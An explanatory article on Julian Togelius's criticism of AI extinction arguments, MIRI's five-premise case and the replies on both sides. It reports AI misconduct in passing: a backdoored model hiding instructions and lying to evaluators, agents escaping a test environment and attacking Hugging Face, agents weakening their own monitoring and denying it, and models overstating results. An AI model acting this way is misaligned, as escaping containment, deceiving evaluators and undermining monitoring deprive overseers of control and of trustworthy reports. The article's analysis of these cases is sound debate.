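# Julian Togelius's criticism of AI extinction arguments, and the replies to it

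## Togelius and the extinction argument he rejects

Julian Togelius is a computer scientist who studies artificial intelligence and video games. Since 2022 he has also argued in public, mostly on his personal blog, that the case for human extinction by AI is confused. His latest statement of that view is a November 2026 article with five co-authors. *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) calls any rational estimate of the probability of AI doom "minuscule". Togelius disputes that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, but he doesn't dispute that AI is powerful or that it can do harm. In 2025 he began to warn of a different danger, that AI could leave people with nothing meaningful to do.

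### His work on games and "more general" AI

Togelius came to AI from philosophy. New York University's engineering school lists a bachelor's degree in philosophy from Lund University, a master's in evolutionary and adaptive systems from Sussex and a 2007 doctorate in computer science from Essex. At NYU he has directed the Game Innovation Lab. In one of its projects, researchers had the language model GPT-4 write puzzles in the style of the New York Times game Connections. Players judged these at least as enjoyable, creative and difficult as the official puzzles in roughly half of head-to-head comparisons. The researchers split the work into small jobs and gave the model a different role in each (puzzle creator, editor, difficulty assessor). Togelius stressed that the model was "not in the driving seat". In *Advice for young researchers*, published in November, Togelius (2026) wrote that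 he is moving to a new university and recruiting a whole new lab.

MIT Press published Togelius's short book *Artificial General Intelligence* in September 2024. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a disputed term for an AI able to do most or all of the mental work that humans can do. Togelius (2025) explained in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading* that a central argument of the book is that nobody can define AGI and that the concept is unlikely ever to be useful. The book does not forecast AGI's arrival.

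This doubt predates the book. In July 2022 Togelius posted a one-page statement of his research vision, which was to build "more general" AI, meaning a single system that can do a large variety of different mental tasks. He added that he doesn't think truly general intelligence, the ability to solve any solvable task, could exist. He proposed pursuing more general AI through games. Software would generate a stream of virtual worlds, choosing whatever would best help the current agents develop. The agents would learn within their lifetimes and evolve over generations, and human players would add new challenges. Togelius has spent some twenty years trying to make AI systems more versatile. He objects to what other people infer from the word "general", but he isn't skeptical about progress in AI.

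Togelius, who has questioned the financial motives of others in this debate, has industry roles of his own. He co-founded modl.ai, which makes AI tools for playing and testing games, and has been head of AI at Nof1, which develops AI for financial markets. In September 2025, he joined the AI Council of the game-engine company Unity.

### The extinction argument

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, traces the argument to I. J. Good in 1965 and Nick Bostrom in 2014. Good, a British mathematician, described a process he called an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves itself, gets better at improving itself, and so rapidly outstrips humans. Bostrom, a philosopher, added an argument about goals in *Superintelligence*. He argued that a very capable machine could have almost any goal, and that nearly all goals would give it a reason, even without malice, to gather resources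 and protect itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky did the most to turn this into a movement. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and started the web forum LessWrong, where writers and readers who call themselves rationalists developed many of the arguments for AI extinction risk. Others call anyone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone a "doomer", usually dismissively. Togelius applies the word to both the people and the argument.

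MIRI's *The Problem*, from 2025, gives the argument in its present form. Stripped down, it has five premises:

1. AI comes to surpass humans at nearly all mental work.
2. It then goes far beyond us, because it improves itself or because people keep scaling it up. The result is a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental work.
3. It pursues goals, and its goals differ from ours.
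4. For most goals, gaining power helps and getting shut down hurts.
5. Humans cannot stop it.

From these MIRI concludes that human extinction is the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

The first two premises are supported mostly by the claim that human ability is not a natural stopping point. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. One system, AlphaGo Zero, went from no knowledge of the game to playing better than any human in three days. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Evolution could not easily enlarge the human brain because the birth canal can only widen so far, whereas engineers can sometimes give an AI more computing power by connecting more chips. Self-improvement is another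 reason to think AI could surpass humans, but most of the reasons don't depend on it. The weakest part of the argument is the extrapolation from Go, which has fixed rules and a clear winner and lets a program play itself millions of times. An AI could not get similar practice at running a laboratory or outmaneuvering a government.

MIRI argues for the third premise in two parts. First, a machine that can finish long and difficult projects must keep working toward a target when things go wrong. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plans whenever its opponent interferes but always aims to win. MIRI means only this by goal-oriented behavior, and explicitly excludes human-like desires and emotions from the definition. Second, developers don't know how to choose the target. They grow neural networks by training and have no method for writing a particular goal into one,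 or for checking that it is there. MIRI compares this to natural selection, which "trained" humans to leave descendants but gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste led people to nutritious food until they invented junk food.

The fourth premise follows from the third with few further assumptions. Suppose an AI's goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall would be. So is a programmer who wants to give the AI a new goal, or anyone about to switch it off, because either would stop it from moving the ball. The AI would treat these people as obstacles even without a survival instinct, as long as it was competent and persistent.

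MIRI supports the fifth premise by pointing to deception and to how far a superintelligence would exceed human ability in economic and military matters as well as scientific ones. In the 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiment, researchers at Anthropic gave a model secret instructions during training, and the model kept them secret during evaluations. It also calculated, though incompetently, when to lie to its evaluators. Engineers normally learn by failing and trying again, but MIRI fears that people would not get another try after the first serious failure with a superintelligence. This premise depends more than the others on assumptions about society, because defending it requires explaining how superior thinking turns into control over armies, power grids and supply chains that people currently run.

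### How much of it people need to believe

MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't intervene aggressively. Most people who take the risk seriously have not endorsed such a definite claim. The best-known public statement, from 2023, gives no mechanism or probability and only calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Bill Gates, according to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Hinton once suggested a 10% chance within 20 years, and in April 2024 he said the risk was more than 50%.

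Some arithmetic shows how different these positions are. Suppose the argument needs all five premises, and give each one a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. To reach 90% overall, each premise needs about 98%. To reach 10%, each needs only about 63%. A critic who makes every premise look shaky has therefore done real damage to MIRI's estimate and hardly touched Hinton's lower one. Getting the total down to one in a thousand would mean holding each premise to about 25%. (The calculation is crude, since it ignores any route to catastrophe that skips a premise.)

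Many people who worry about AI don't rely on an intelligence explosion. Ordinary engineering could produce very capable systems over some decades, and institutions could hand decisions to them one at a time until nobody can take back control. Togelius (2025) raises a mild version of this concern in *Making AI Political*, where he asks what happens if AI systems run important parts of society without effective human control. He treats it as a matter for legislation and doesn't link it to extinction.

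### Where his objections land

These are his main texts on the subject, with a few from 2026 that bear on it less directly:

- 29 November 2022, *The Cult of Gai*: a parable that likens belief in AI doom to a millenarian cult.
- 3 April 2023, *Is Elden Ring an existential risk to humanity?*: the argument falls apart without the word "intelligence".
- 26 August 2023, *Analogies for thinking about intelligence as a quantity*: intelligence may not be the kind of thing that can grow without limit.
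- 1 November 2023, *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms*: effective AI safety laws would require surveillance of personal computers.
- 24 September 2024, *Artificial General Intelligence*: the book.
- 23 January 2025, *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*: a case for naming specific capabilities instead.
- 22 June 2025, *What is automatable and who is replaceable?*: most jobs rest on trust and responsibility, which machines don't take over.
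- 13 August 2025, *AI Allergy*: AI will probably turn out to be a normal technology.
- 17 August 2025, *Star Trek, The Culture, and the meaning of life*: a preference for futures that humans run.
- 27 August 2025, *Mandatory open-sourcing*: a thought experiment about making every expensive model public.
- 8 December 2025, *Please, don't automate science!*: a protest against research without humans.
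- 29 December 2025, *Making AI Political*: a survey of the political questions, from jobs to loss of control.
- 1 March 2026, *Saving peer review from AI slop requires getting rid of anonymous submissions*: a human should answer for every paper.
- 4 November 2026, *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*: the joint article against predictions of imminent AGI.
- 10 November 2026, *Advice for young researchers*: how to do a doctorate when agents can write papers.

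The posts about intelligence challenge the first two premises, because "surpassing" humans and going "far beyond" them both seem to assume a single scale. In the Elden Ring post, Togelius also challenges the premise that humans couldn't stop a superintelligence, noting that the most powerful people on earth are not obviously the ones with the highest IQs. He also asks which systems "want" anything, which bears on the premise about goals. The premise about power and shutdown gets the least attention, and the Elden Ring post reduces it to a joke that the machine kills everyone because that is "the cool thing to do".

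Togelius's cult comparison is meant to explain why people believe the conclusion. It doesn't dispute any premise, and the explanation could be accurate even if the conclusion were true. In the post on regulation, he sets the premises aside and considers the downsides of acting on them. In his 2025 warnings, he takes seriously something close to the first premise, that machines might do everything researchers do, and objects to living in a world where they do. According to NYU Tandon's *AGI's ETA*, an undated note on a press feature, he sees a greater risk in a society that outsources too much of its thinking than in machine takeover.

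The November 2026 article is the most direct attack on self-improvement that carries his name. It responds to a paper in which Alan Chan and a team that includes Hinton and Yoshua Bengio predict that AI will fully automate AI research by 2028 and that an intelligence explosion will follow. Hattiangadi and colleagues reply that progress depends on many things at once, including model architecture, hardware design and data, and that a bottleneck in any of them could stall it. They also ask why machines should manage to build something smarter than humans when humans don't know how. Possible bottlenecks are a good reason to distrust a date like 2028, but a much weaker reason to think the probability of doom is tiny. Hattiangadi and colleagues move from one conclusion to the other, first calling the claim that AGI is near "highly uncertain" and a few paragraphs later calling the chance of doom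 "vanishingly slim". Six days after the article appeared, Togelius wrote that agents are now "in some senses, superhuman" at coding and mathematics, and that an agent can turn a research idea into a finished paper. He finds the typical paper solid but boring. Producing such papers is still some way from inventing a successor, though he expects agents to be much better at complex research next year.

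The same article disputes the premise about goals, using an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing models on hacking exercises when the models broke out of their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, describe swarms of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. Hattiangadi and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means doing a task in a way the designers didn't intend, and compare it to a Roomba's behavior. They argue that the models have no intentions and that OpenAI is responsible, because it trained them to be highly persistent, removed many safeguards and left them running for weeks.

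That may well be right about responsibility. But MIRI's definition of goal-oriented behavior requires only persistence toward an outcome despite obstacles, not intentions, and the article says OpenAI trained that persistence into its models. (MIRI wrote its definition more than a year earlier and was not replying to Togelius or his co-authors.) To refute the premise as MIRI states it, a critic would have to show that such persistence stays weak, or that developers can reliably direct it toward the outcomes they want.

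## The argument that "intelligence" is too vague to support a prediction of doom

Togelius's main objection to the extinction argument is that people who predict doom use "intelligence" to mean several different things, and that their conclusion depends on confusing these meanings. He made this case most fully in *Is Elden Ring an existential risk to humanity?*, published on 3 April 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. He condensed it into a thread on X the next day.

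### The video game comparison

Togelius (2023) asks readers to consider the proposal that Elden Ring, a fantasy game from 2022, threatens humanity as seriously as AI does. Millions of people have installed it. It takes up about 50 gigabytes, nobody entirely understands how it works, it can read and write files on a player's hard drive, and it communicates over the internet. Many of its characters would willingly kill everyone. Nobody believes the game itself will do this. Togelius asks why the same worry about other software is any less ridiculous, and goes through the possible answers.

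Togelius argues that calling GPT-4 scary because it is AI, unlike the video game Elden Ring, tells us almost nothing. "AI" is only the name of a research field, he says, and the name dates from a 1956 workshop and makes for good publicity. GPT-4, the image generator Stable Diffusion and the Go program AlphaGo have little in common beyond gradient descent, a method of adjusting a model's numbers step by step to reduce its errors.

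Togelius had said much the same in July 2017. In *Some advice for journalists writing about artificial intelligence*, he wrote that there is no such thing as "an artificial intelligence", and that readers could safely assume that no one system could both play games and draw cats. His point about the word still stands, but the assumption is no longer safe. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argue in a *Nature* commentary that some current systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Even if they are wrong, one model now does jobs that took many separate programs in 2017.

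Another answer is that dangerous systems would have goals, modify themselves and spread. In 2023 Togelius knew of no AI system that did this, unless the terms were defined so loosely that they also covered the video game Elden Ring. Computer viruses had been spreading and altering themselves since the 1980s, and few people worried much about them.

That leaves future systems, which would be dangerous because they would be intelligent. Togelius accepts that the word means something when psychologists test people, since the scores predict things like performance in certain jobs. Outside that setting, he calls it a "weasel word". Some members of the crow family seem to remember locations better than we do, chimpanzees do better on certain short-term memory tasks, and many species are better at recognizing the faces of their own kind. Humans are unmatched at language. Togelius concludes that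 every species has a "scrappy" set of abilities suited to its niche, and that nobody could rank them fairly.

This is a good argument against ranking intelligence on a single scale, but a weak argument against the danger of AI, because an uneven set of abilities can be dangerous if it includes the right ones. A crow's memory for locations gives it no control over what people do to the woods it lives in. Language, and the tools and institutions that people built with it, gave humans power over every animal on Togelius's list.

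Togelius next imagines the smartest person you know thinking ten times faster and having ten times the long-term memory. He expects this person to ace an IQ test and to program very well, but not to take over the world, because society doesn't work that way. He is probably right about one person, but anyone can copy software. A hundred thousand copies of an excellent programmer, working around the clock and sharing what they learn, would resemble a large company or an intelligence agency more than a clever individual. Such organizations sometimes gain great power, though none has conquered the world.

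Togelius proposes banning the words "intelligence", "artificial intelligence" and near-synonyms such as "cognitive powers". Anyone predicting doom would then have to say which systems can improve themselves and by how much, which can trick people, and why society should be so easy to destroy. He wants the answers to rest on concrete capabilities in actual software. He compares simply positing the properties of a superintelligence to the ontological argument, which tries to prove God's existence from the concept of God. Asking for named abilities is fair, but insisting on existing software is harder to defend. It would rule out every warning about a machine until somebody had built it, whereas an engineer who knows the materials and the load can judge a bridge unsafe from its drawings.

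### The alleged equivocation

Togelius thinks many of these arguments share a pattern. He is accusing their proponents of equivocation, the error of using one word in two senses, so that a conclusion seems to follow when it does not. Spelled out, the pattern is:

1. This system has property A.
2. Property B would be dangerous to humanity.
3. People call both A and B "intelligence".
4. So this system, or a better version of it, is dangerous to humanity.

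Let A be skill at writing code and essays, and let B be the ability to outmaneuver governments. Calling both "intelligence" doesn't show that a system with A will also have B. To repair the argument, its defender has to add that A leads to B. B might consist largely of skills like A, or whatever training improves A might also improve B. These are factual claims, and their truth doesn't depend on what the two properties are called. Togelius's criticism therefore applies to people who offer no link between A and B, but it doesn't show that there is no link.

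Some evidence for a link comes from a debate between the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the psychologist Steven Pinker over whether "superintelligence" is a coherent concept. Neither was discussing Togelius. Aaronson gave a qualified yes. He could not state necessary and sufficient conditions, but there were things an AI could do that would lead him to call it superintelligent. Pinker's case against, which Aaronson published on his blog, is that a strategy is only intelligent relative to a goal and an environment, so there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. For example, a clever strategy for winning a basketball game would be a stupid one for losing it on purpose.

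Sarah Constantin, a friend of Aaronson's, answered that Pinker himself defends the "general factor" of human intelligence, a statistical measure that accounts for much of the variation in people's scores on nearly every intelligence test. So people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, which is the kind of link from A to B that the argument depends on.

Togelius accepts the general factor of intelligence for humans but denies that it applies to anything else. His caution about machines is reasonable, and the philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* at least partly supports it, arguing that an AI's excellent score on an IQ test cannot justify assumptions about its other abilities. But on the same view, an AI's odd mistakes don't prove that it lacks outstanding general intelligence. People have to check how well an AI's test score predicts each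 of its other abilities, and they may find that the link is strong.

Togelius has also used "intelligence" in a workable sense. In *Algorithms that select which algorithm should play which game*, Togelius (2016) wrote that intelligence means performing all or most tasks well within "some reasonably general domain". Researchers can ask how wide that domain has become for a given AI without settling what intelligence ultimately is.

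### Reception and replies

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who has also written skeptically about claims for AI, endorsed the argument the day after the post appeared, calling the thread and the post "excellent" on why AI doomerism is "ill-conceived" (Mitchell 2023). *AI Researcher Says AI Threat To Humanity's Existence Is 'Ridiculous'*, an article on the technology site BGR, mostly retells the post and adds that not all AI researchers agree.

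Togelius (2023) wrote in the thread that the two camps rarely talk because many AI researchers don't want to engage with doomers from LessWrong, since doing so means accepting a set of concepts that is "fundamentally broken". No safety researcher or member of the rationalist community seems to have published a detailed reply to his argument that "intelligence" is too vague, so the best answers come from people who were arguing with somebody else.

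*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a 2017 parody by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, recycles familiar objections to superintelligence as proofs that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Togelius responded in August 2023 in *Analogies for thinking about intelligence as a quantity*. He finds the jokes clever but says they only work if intelligence is the same sort of thing as mass. Mass has a simple definition that doesn't depend on any organism or machine, and nobody has found a similar one for intelligence.

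Togelius also suggests that intelligence could be like a computer's speed in instructions per second, which means different things on different machines. It could need a direction, as speed does, so that going one way rules out going the opposite way. It could resemble color, which has several components, each with a maximum. Or it could be like funniness. People roughly agree that some jokes are better than others, but it is hard to imagine a joke that scores 100 on a scale where the funniest you have heard is a 10. Togelius admits that he is confused, and claims only that it is "very questionable" to treat intelligence as one unbounded number. He adds that IQ tests have a ceiling, so nobody can score 500, but a limit on what the tests can measure doesn't show that intelligence itself has a limit.

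His answer also overlooks one of the parody's better jokes, in which Garfinkel and colleagues ask whether "human-level largeness" refers to height, weight or volume, and pretend that the question makes the idea meaningless. Size in the everyday sense isn't a single number either, yet a cargo ship is larger than a person by any of these measures. Similarly, a machine could be better than people at most of the skills that matter for gaining power, even if nobody could combine those skills into one score. The comparison with size doesn't show whether anyone will build such a machine.

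In January 2025 Togelius argued that if AGI means solving every possible problem, the no-free-lunch theorem rules it out. Roughly, the theorem holds that no method beats any other when you average over all possible problems. François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, had already used this theorem in an essay against the intelligence explosion. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) answers that the theorem gives equal weight to every conceivable problem, including those with no pattern, while the actual world is full of patterns, and some problem-solvers in it are more general than others. This reply does not refute Togelius's narrower point that nothing can solve every possible problem, but the extinction argument does not require a machine that can. The reply also only assesses Chollet's arguments and does not try to prove that an explosion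 will happen.

Togelius also offers the best definition of AGI he can: a system that does about 90% of economically important tasks, excluding physical work, as well and as cheaply as an average professional. He rejects it because the tasks keep changing. Copying manuscripts was once skilled work for monks, so by this definition people have already reached AGI several times. You could fix the list of tasks as of January 2025, but then AGI would mean something else a year later. This is a fair objection to the term, but it does little to address worries about the technology, since a system that could do 90% of the January 2025 list would matter a great deal whatever it was called.

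His more useful point is that "reaching AGI" suggests a single event, with different rules before and after, and that people who believe in such an event should give a separate argument that it will happen. He praises Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for avoiding the term and discussing particular fields in detail. So Togelius does think people can discuss very powerful AI in acceptable language.

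### The argument without the word

We can restate the extinction argument without the word "intelligence" by naming four abilities instead: carrying out long plans, breaking into computers, persuading people and doing AI research.

1. Developers build systems that are better than teams of experts at all four.
2. These systems use their skill at research to build still better successors, faster than people can check them.
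3. The successors keep working toward some outcome when people get in the way, and it is not one that people chose.
4. They break into other computers to run copies of themselves, and persuade or pay people to help, so that nobody can switch them off.
5. They gain the physical means to kill everyone, and pursuing their outcome leads them to do it.

Most of this holds up quite well. The forecast about the four abilities is now easier to test because researchers can measure each one separately. The claim about unwanted outcomes still depends only on persistence. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were already combining planning with hacking.

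Banning the word "superintelligence" most weakens the last step of the argument, where the system gains physical control. Breaking into computers doesn't give a system control of mines and factories, and being able to persuade some people doesn't mean it can persuade enough of them. The word makes these difficulties easy to skip, because a superintelligence is by definition better than us at nearly everything. If the word is banned, somebody has to explain how the system gets from computers to physical control, perhaps through laboratories and factories that people already let it run. Togelius writes that doom arguments tend to "dissolve" once their fuzzy abstractions are gone. This one becomes much less certain but doesn't dissolve, and most of what remains concerns abilities that people can test.

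The same rule applies to skeptics. Under *Don't expect AGI anytime soon*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by another skeptic, a commenter asked the writer to set aside the word "intelligence" and name a specific capability that machines would need for a takeover, and that they had a significant chance of gaining in 500 years but no chance of gaining by 2043. The writer replied that there is nothing insubstantial about semantics, which is true but doesn't name a capability. Togelius's complaint has also been made within the rationalist community. *The Futility of Intelligence*, a LessWrong post, objects to the word on the grounds that calling a chess computer a "thinking machine" explains no more than saying "It's not a stone!"

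### Self-improvement and the supply chain

In November 2023 Togelius wrote that he had dealt with the intelligence explosion in three earlier posts. These are probably the Elden Ring post, the August post and a 2020 essay. In the essay, he compares the whole debate to medieval discussions of how much space angels take up. He says the question is meaningless if you don't believe in angels, and he feels the same way about superintelligence.

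The essay also contains his best argument about self-improvement. To be as charitable as possible, he defines intelligence as "whatever is needed to make AI", and then asks what that includes. The core of the Linux operating system alone has 28 million lines of code from around 14,000 developers. The chips come from a handful of companies, which rely on specialized equipment and on minerals from a few deposits. No single person could build all of this. Togelius infers that bottlenecks limit what improving a single layer can achieve, a point he and his co-authors made again in 2026. By his definition, the intelligent agent is civilization as a whole, and the intelligence explosion has been under way for a long time, with humans as "integral parts".

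Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* later divided the problem along similar lines, though not in reply to Togelius. It distinguishes an explosion driven by software alone from one that also includes better chip technology, and from a "full-stack" explosion that includes chip production too. The supply chain Togelius describes is a serious obstacle to a software-only explosion, but much less of one to a full-stack explosion, in which machines improve the supply chain as well.

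Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it. The civilization that Togelius describes would fall near the human end of that range, but he gives no reason why it should stay there. Humans are integral to it because he chose a broad definition. How long they remain so depends on how much of the work machines learn to do.

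### What AI systems did in 2026

Recent evidence has weakened Togelius's claim that existing systems have no more goals than Elden Ring. In October 2026 Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. The same month, ABC News described two more recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's monitoring of them. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence, but said that it had no satisfying explanation. These cases show software working around the people in charge of it, which Elden Ring has never done, though they don't show that the agents have lasting aims of their own or want power.

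The evidence on self-improvement is more mixed. In 2023 Togelius granted only that someone could "rig" a language model to train on its own output, and he said the benefits were unclear. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that the share of its AI research and development work led by its model Claude had risen from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Humans supervised that work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

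A month later, the research group Epoch AI published a less favorable result. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

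The two findings are compatible because a model can lead a large share of a company's research without having the ideas that move the field forward. Epoch's test matters more for Togelius's argument, because a software-only explosion would require models to keep finding better methods after they had used up the ones humans gave them.

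## The comparison with a cult, and the case against AI safety laws

Togelius has also asked why people believe the extinction argument, who profits from it and what drawbacks acting on it would have. The answers affect how much its proponents should be trusted and what governments should do while the argument remains unsettled.

### The parable of Gai

On 29 November 2022, the day before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Togelius (2022) posted *The Cult of Gai*, a short parable about a religion whose followers expect a deity named Gai (presumably a play on "general AI") to appear soon and destroy humanity. The followers ask whether they could control Gai, contain it or make it more like themselves, and decide each time that Gai is too smart for that. The religion then turns into a millenarian cult, one that expects the world as we know it to end soon. Its charismatic leader says humanity has a more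 than 99% chance of ceasing to exist.

When outsiders ask how anyone can be so sure, the followers point to omens in new technology. They think people should stop developing this technology, but they also think society is too sick to stop and may deserve Gai's wrath. They can't say what Gai will look like or want, only that it will be smarter than any human and will teach itself to become even smarter.

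Togelius doesn't name a real leader or group. He writes that an outsider might tell the followers that every earlier millenarian cult was wrong, that their sophisticated arguments only make sense to people who already believe, and that people invent gods in the image of their own obsessions. Some cultures had warrior or fertility gods, and a culture that idolizes smartness invents Gai. He expects none of this to change a follower's mind. Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the parable. Togelius returned to the theme in 2025, when he compared belief in the singularity to the Rapture.

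The point about obsessions proves little. A fear can suit its period because people are projecting, or because something dangerous has just been invented. People began to fear nuclear war once they had nuclear weapons, for example, and Togelius accepts that those weapons threaten humanity's existence.

There are counterexamples to Togelius's claim that the arguments persuade only believers. Hinton spent decades developing neural networks, then left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice an AI exterminating them and turn the computers off. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, point out that by 2023 he saw AI as an existential risk, although he worried more about malicious people than about a superintelligence.

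### What a record of false alarms is worth

The failed predictions are better evidence. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists four earlier technological threats that many people expected to end civilization: nuclear war, pollution and resource depletion, overpopulation, and global warming. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) adds the Y2K computer bug and Yudkowsky's own earlier claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The reviewer also says that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

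How much this record should lower anyone's estimate depends on which predictions are counted. By Laplace's rule of succession, if something has failed to happen on *n* similar occasions, its chance on the next occasion is roughly 1/(*n* + 2). That gives about 17% for the four alarms on Palladium's list and about 0.1% for a thousand religious prophecies. The rule is only a starting point, because it leaves out everything specific to AI, and the dangers of nuclear war and global warming have not passed.

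*On AI Doom*, a Substack essay, argues that there have been few scientifically serious fears of human extinction, and that these began with nuclear weapons. It agrees that we should mostly ignore today's fears if every generation had produced equally well-reasoned ones. If its history is right, the record of past fears is a good reason to distrust a 99% estimate of the risk, but gives little reason to call the risk minuscule.

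Another problem with counting failures is that nobody would be around to record a correct prediction of extinction, so any list of such predictions will consist entirely of failures, however dangerous the past was. We can learn more about how confident people go wrong from predictions of smaller disasters, such as Malthus's forecast that population would outrun food, because there would be survivors to record the correct ones.

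### The rationalists on cults

Almost fifteen years before the parable, Yudkowsky wrote an essay on the same danger, *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult*. It starts with an allegation that Wikipedia's top administrators had a secret mailing list and were obsessed with banning critics. Yudkowsky argues that groups with an unusual goal drift toward hero worship and hostility to outsiders because their members are human, so the allegation, if true, can be explained without any flaw in the idea of an encyclopedia. He compares the drift to food spoiling in a refrigerator after the power goes off. A group can only slow the drift through constant effort, and calling itself "rational" doesn't help. He would ask "How much cultishness and where?" rather than whether a group is a cult.

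This essay answers the parable in advance by explaining how a group could be cultish and still be right. But it also gives critics a reason to look for cultish behavior, and they have found some. Brennan, in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs that came out of the rationalist community. Brennan is a rationalist and interviewed ten people with ties to such groups. The best known, the Zizians, have links to six violent deaths. At an organization called Leverage Research, some staff came to believe in demons and fought each other with occult rituals.

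Brennan considers the wider community "remarkably functional" and says Yudkowsky shows little interest in running a cult. The article traces the Zizians' violence to an obscure version of decision theory, under which they should always escalate when threatened, rather than to a belief in AI doom. That belief still plays a part, because people who think humanity is about to go extinct find it hard to care about being a nurse or a novelist, and those who can't find useful work on AI safety may attach themselves to any project that promises to help. So Togelius's worry about "young souls" has some basis.

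Brennan also found that groups stayed healthier when they had practical outside goals, such as learning to program, and got worse when they spent ten hours at a time discussing each other's psychology. AI safety research can be checked against results, because experiments on models sometimes fail, but the extinction forecast itself can't be checked in time to help anyone.

### Do warnings of doom crowd out present harms?

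In the Elden Ring post, Togelius complained that the "doomer discourse" was sucking "much of the oxygen out of the room". He wanted people to discuss impersonation, hidden biases and "widespread machine bullshitting" instead. Many critics of AI companies also say that talk of extinction draws attention away from other harms, and researchers have tested whether it does.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the US and the UK. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, some participants saw headlines about AI catastrophe, while others saw headlines about present harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe but did not make them less concerned about present harms,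 which worried participants more than catastrophe did.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post about the distraction charge in general, concludes that the charge "simply is not true". It adds that Hoes was unlikely to be biased toward this result, since she calls existential risk "sci-fi doom". But the experiments measured what individuals think after reading headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Legislatures may find it harder to act on both kinds of risk than individuals find it to worry about both.

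The best evidence on whether talk of extinction distracts institutions from current problems is what politicians did. Swoboda and colleagues observe that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed the one about catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. They also cite evidence that funding for AI ethics organizations continued as talk of extinction grew, although they concede that some distraction is possible. One of the coauthors, Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development. The examples end in 2024. They show that legislators can handle both subjects, but not that attention to one never reduces attention to the other.

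### Do companies promote the fear?

In November 2023 Togelius called the existential threat a figment of "hyperactive imaginations", boosted by corporations that "stand to win from regulating away their competition". Regulation could plausibly reduce competition, because a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and safety tests over billions in revenue and a startup can't.

But it doesn't explain where the fear came from, since Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965. Swoboda and colleagues also point out that companies facing regulation usually play down the risks of their products, citing tobacco and energy as examples. In 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company had used restrictive agreements to keep staff from warning regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted to frighten regulators would have little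 reason to block those warnings.

Some people who play down the dangers of AI have commercial interests too. Nick Clegg, who dismissed many predictions about AI as speculative and "futuristic", was then president of global affairs at Meta, which was giving away its own models and had much to lose from limits on them. A company may well lobby for rules that hurt its rivals, but readers then have to examine the particular rule, because the company's motives are not evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

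### The case against AI safety laws

Togelius devoted most of that November 2023 post to a different question, which was what kind of law could prevent AI from causing extinction if the danger were real. People often propose to treat AI like nuclear weapons. He replies that a bomb takes uranium, specialized centrifuges, billions of dollars and thousands of people, all of which governments can track. Society also loses nothing when governments control bombs strictly. AI runs on arithmetic that any computer can do, and people use it whenever they make a video call or read a social network. His argument then goes roughly like this:

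1. Different methods can give software the same capability. Programs can plan by tree search or by evolutionary algorithms, for example.
2. If a law restricts one method, researchers will switch to another, and nobody can predict which method will bring the next breakthrough.
3. Any method can in principle run on personal computers, or on many of them working together.
4. An effective law would therefore have to monitor what people compute on their own devices, using a definition of advanced AI that keeps changing.
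5. People live, communicate and express themselves through computers, so this would mean surveillance that would make "Stasi and Big Brother blush".

He concludes that freedom of speech includes a "freedom to compute" and that lawmakers should ban any attempt to regulate large models. They could still regulate products that use AI, such as software for credit scoring or cancer diagnosis.

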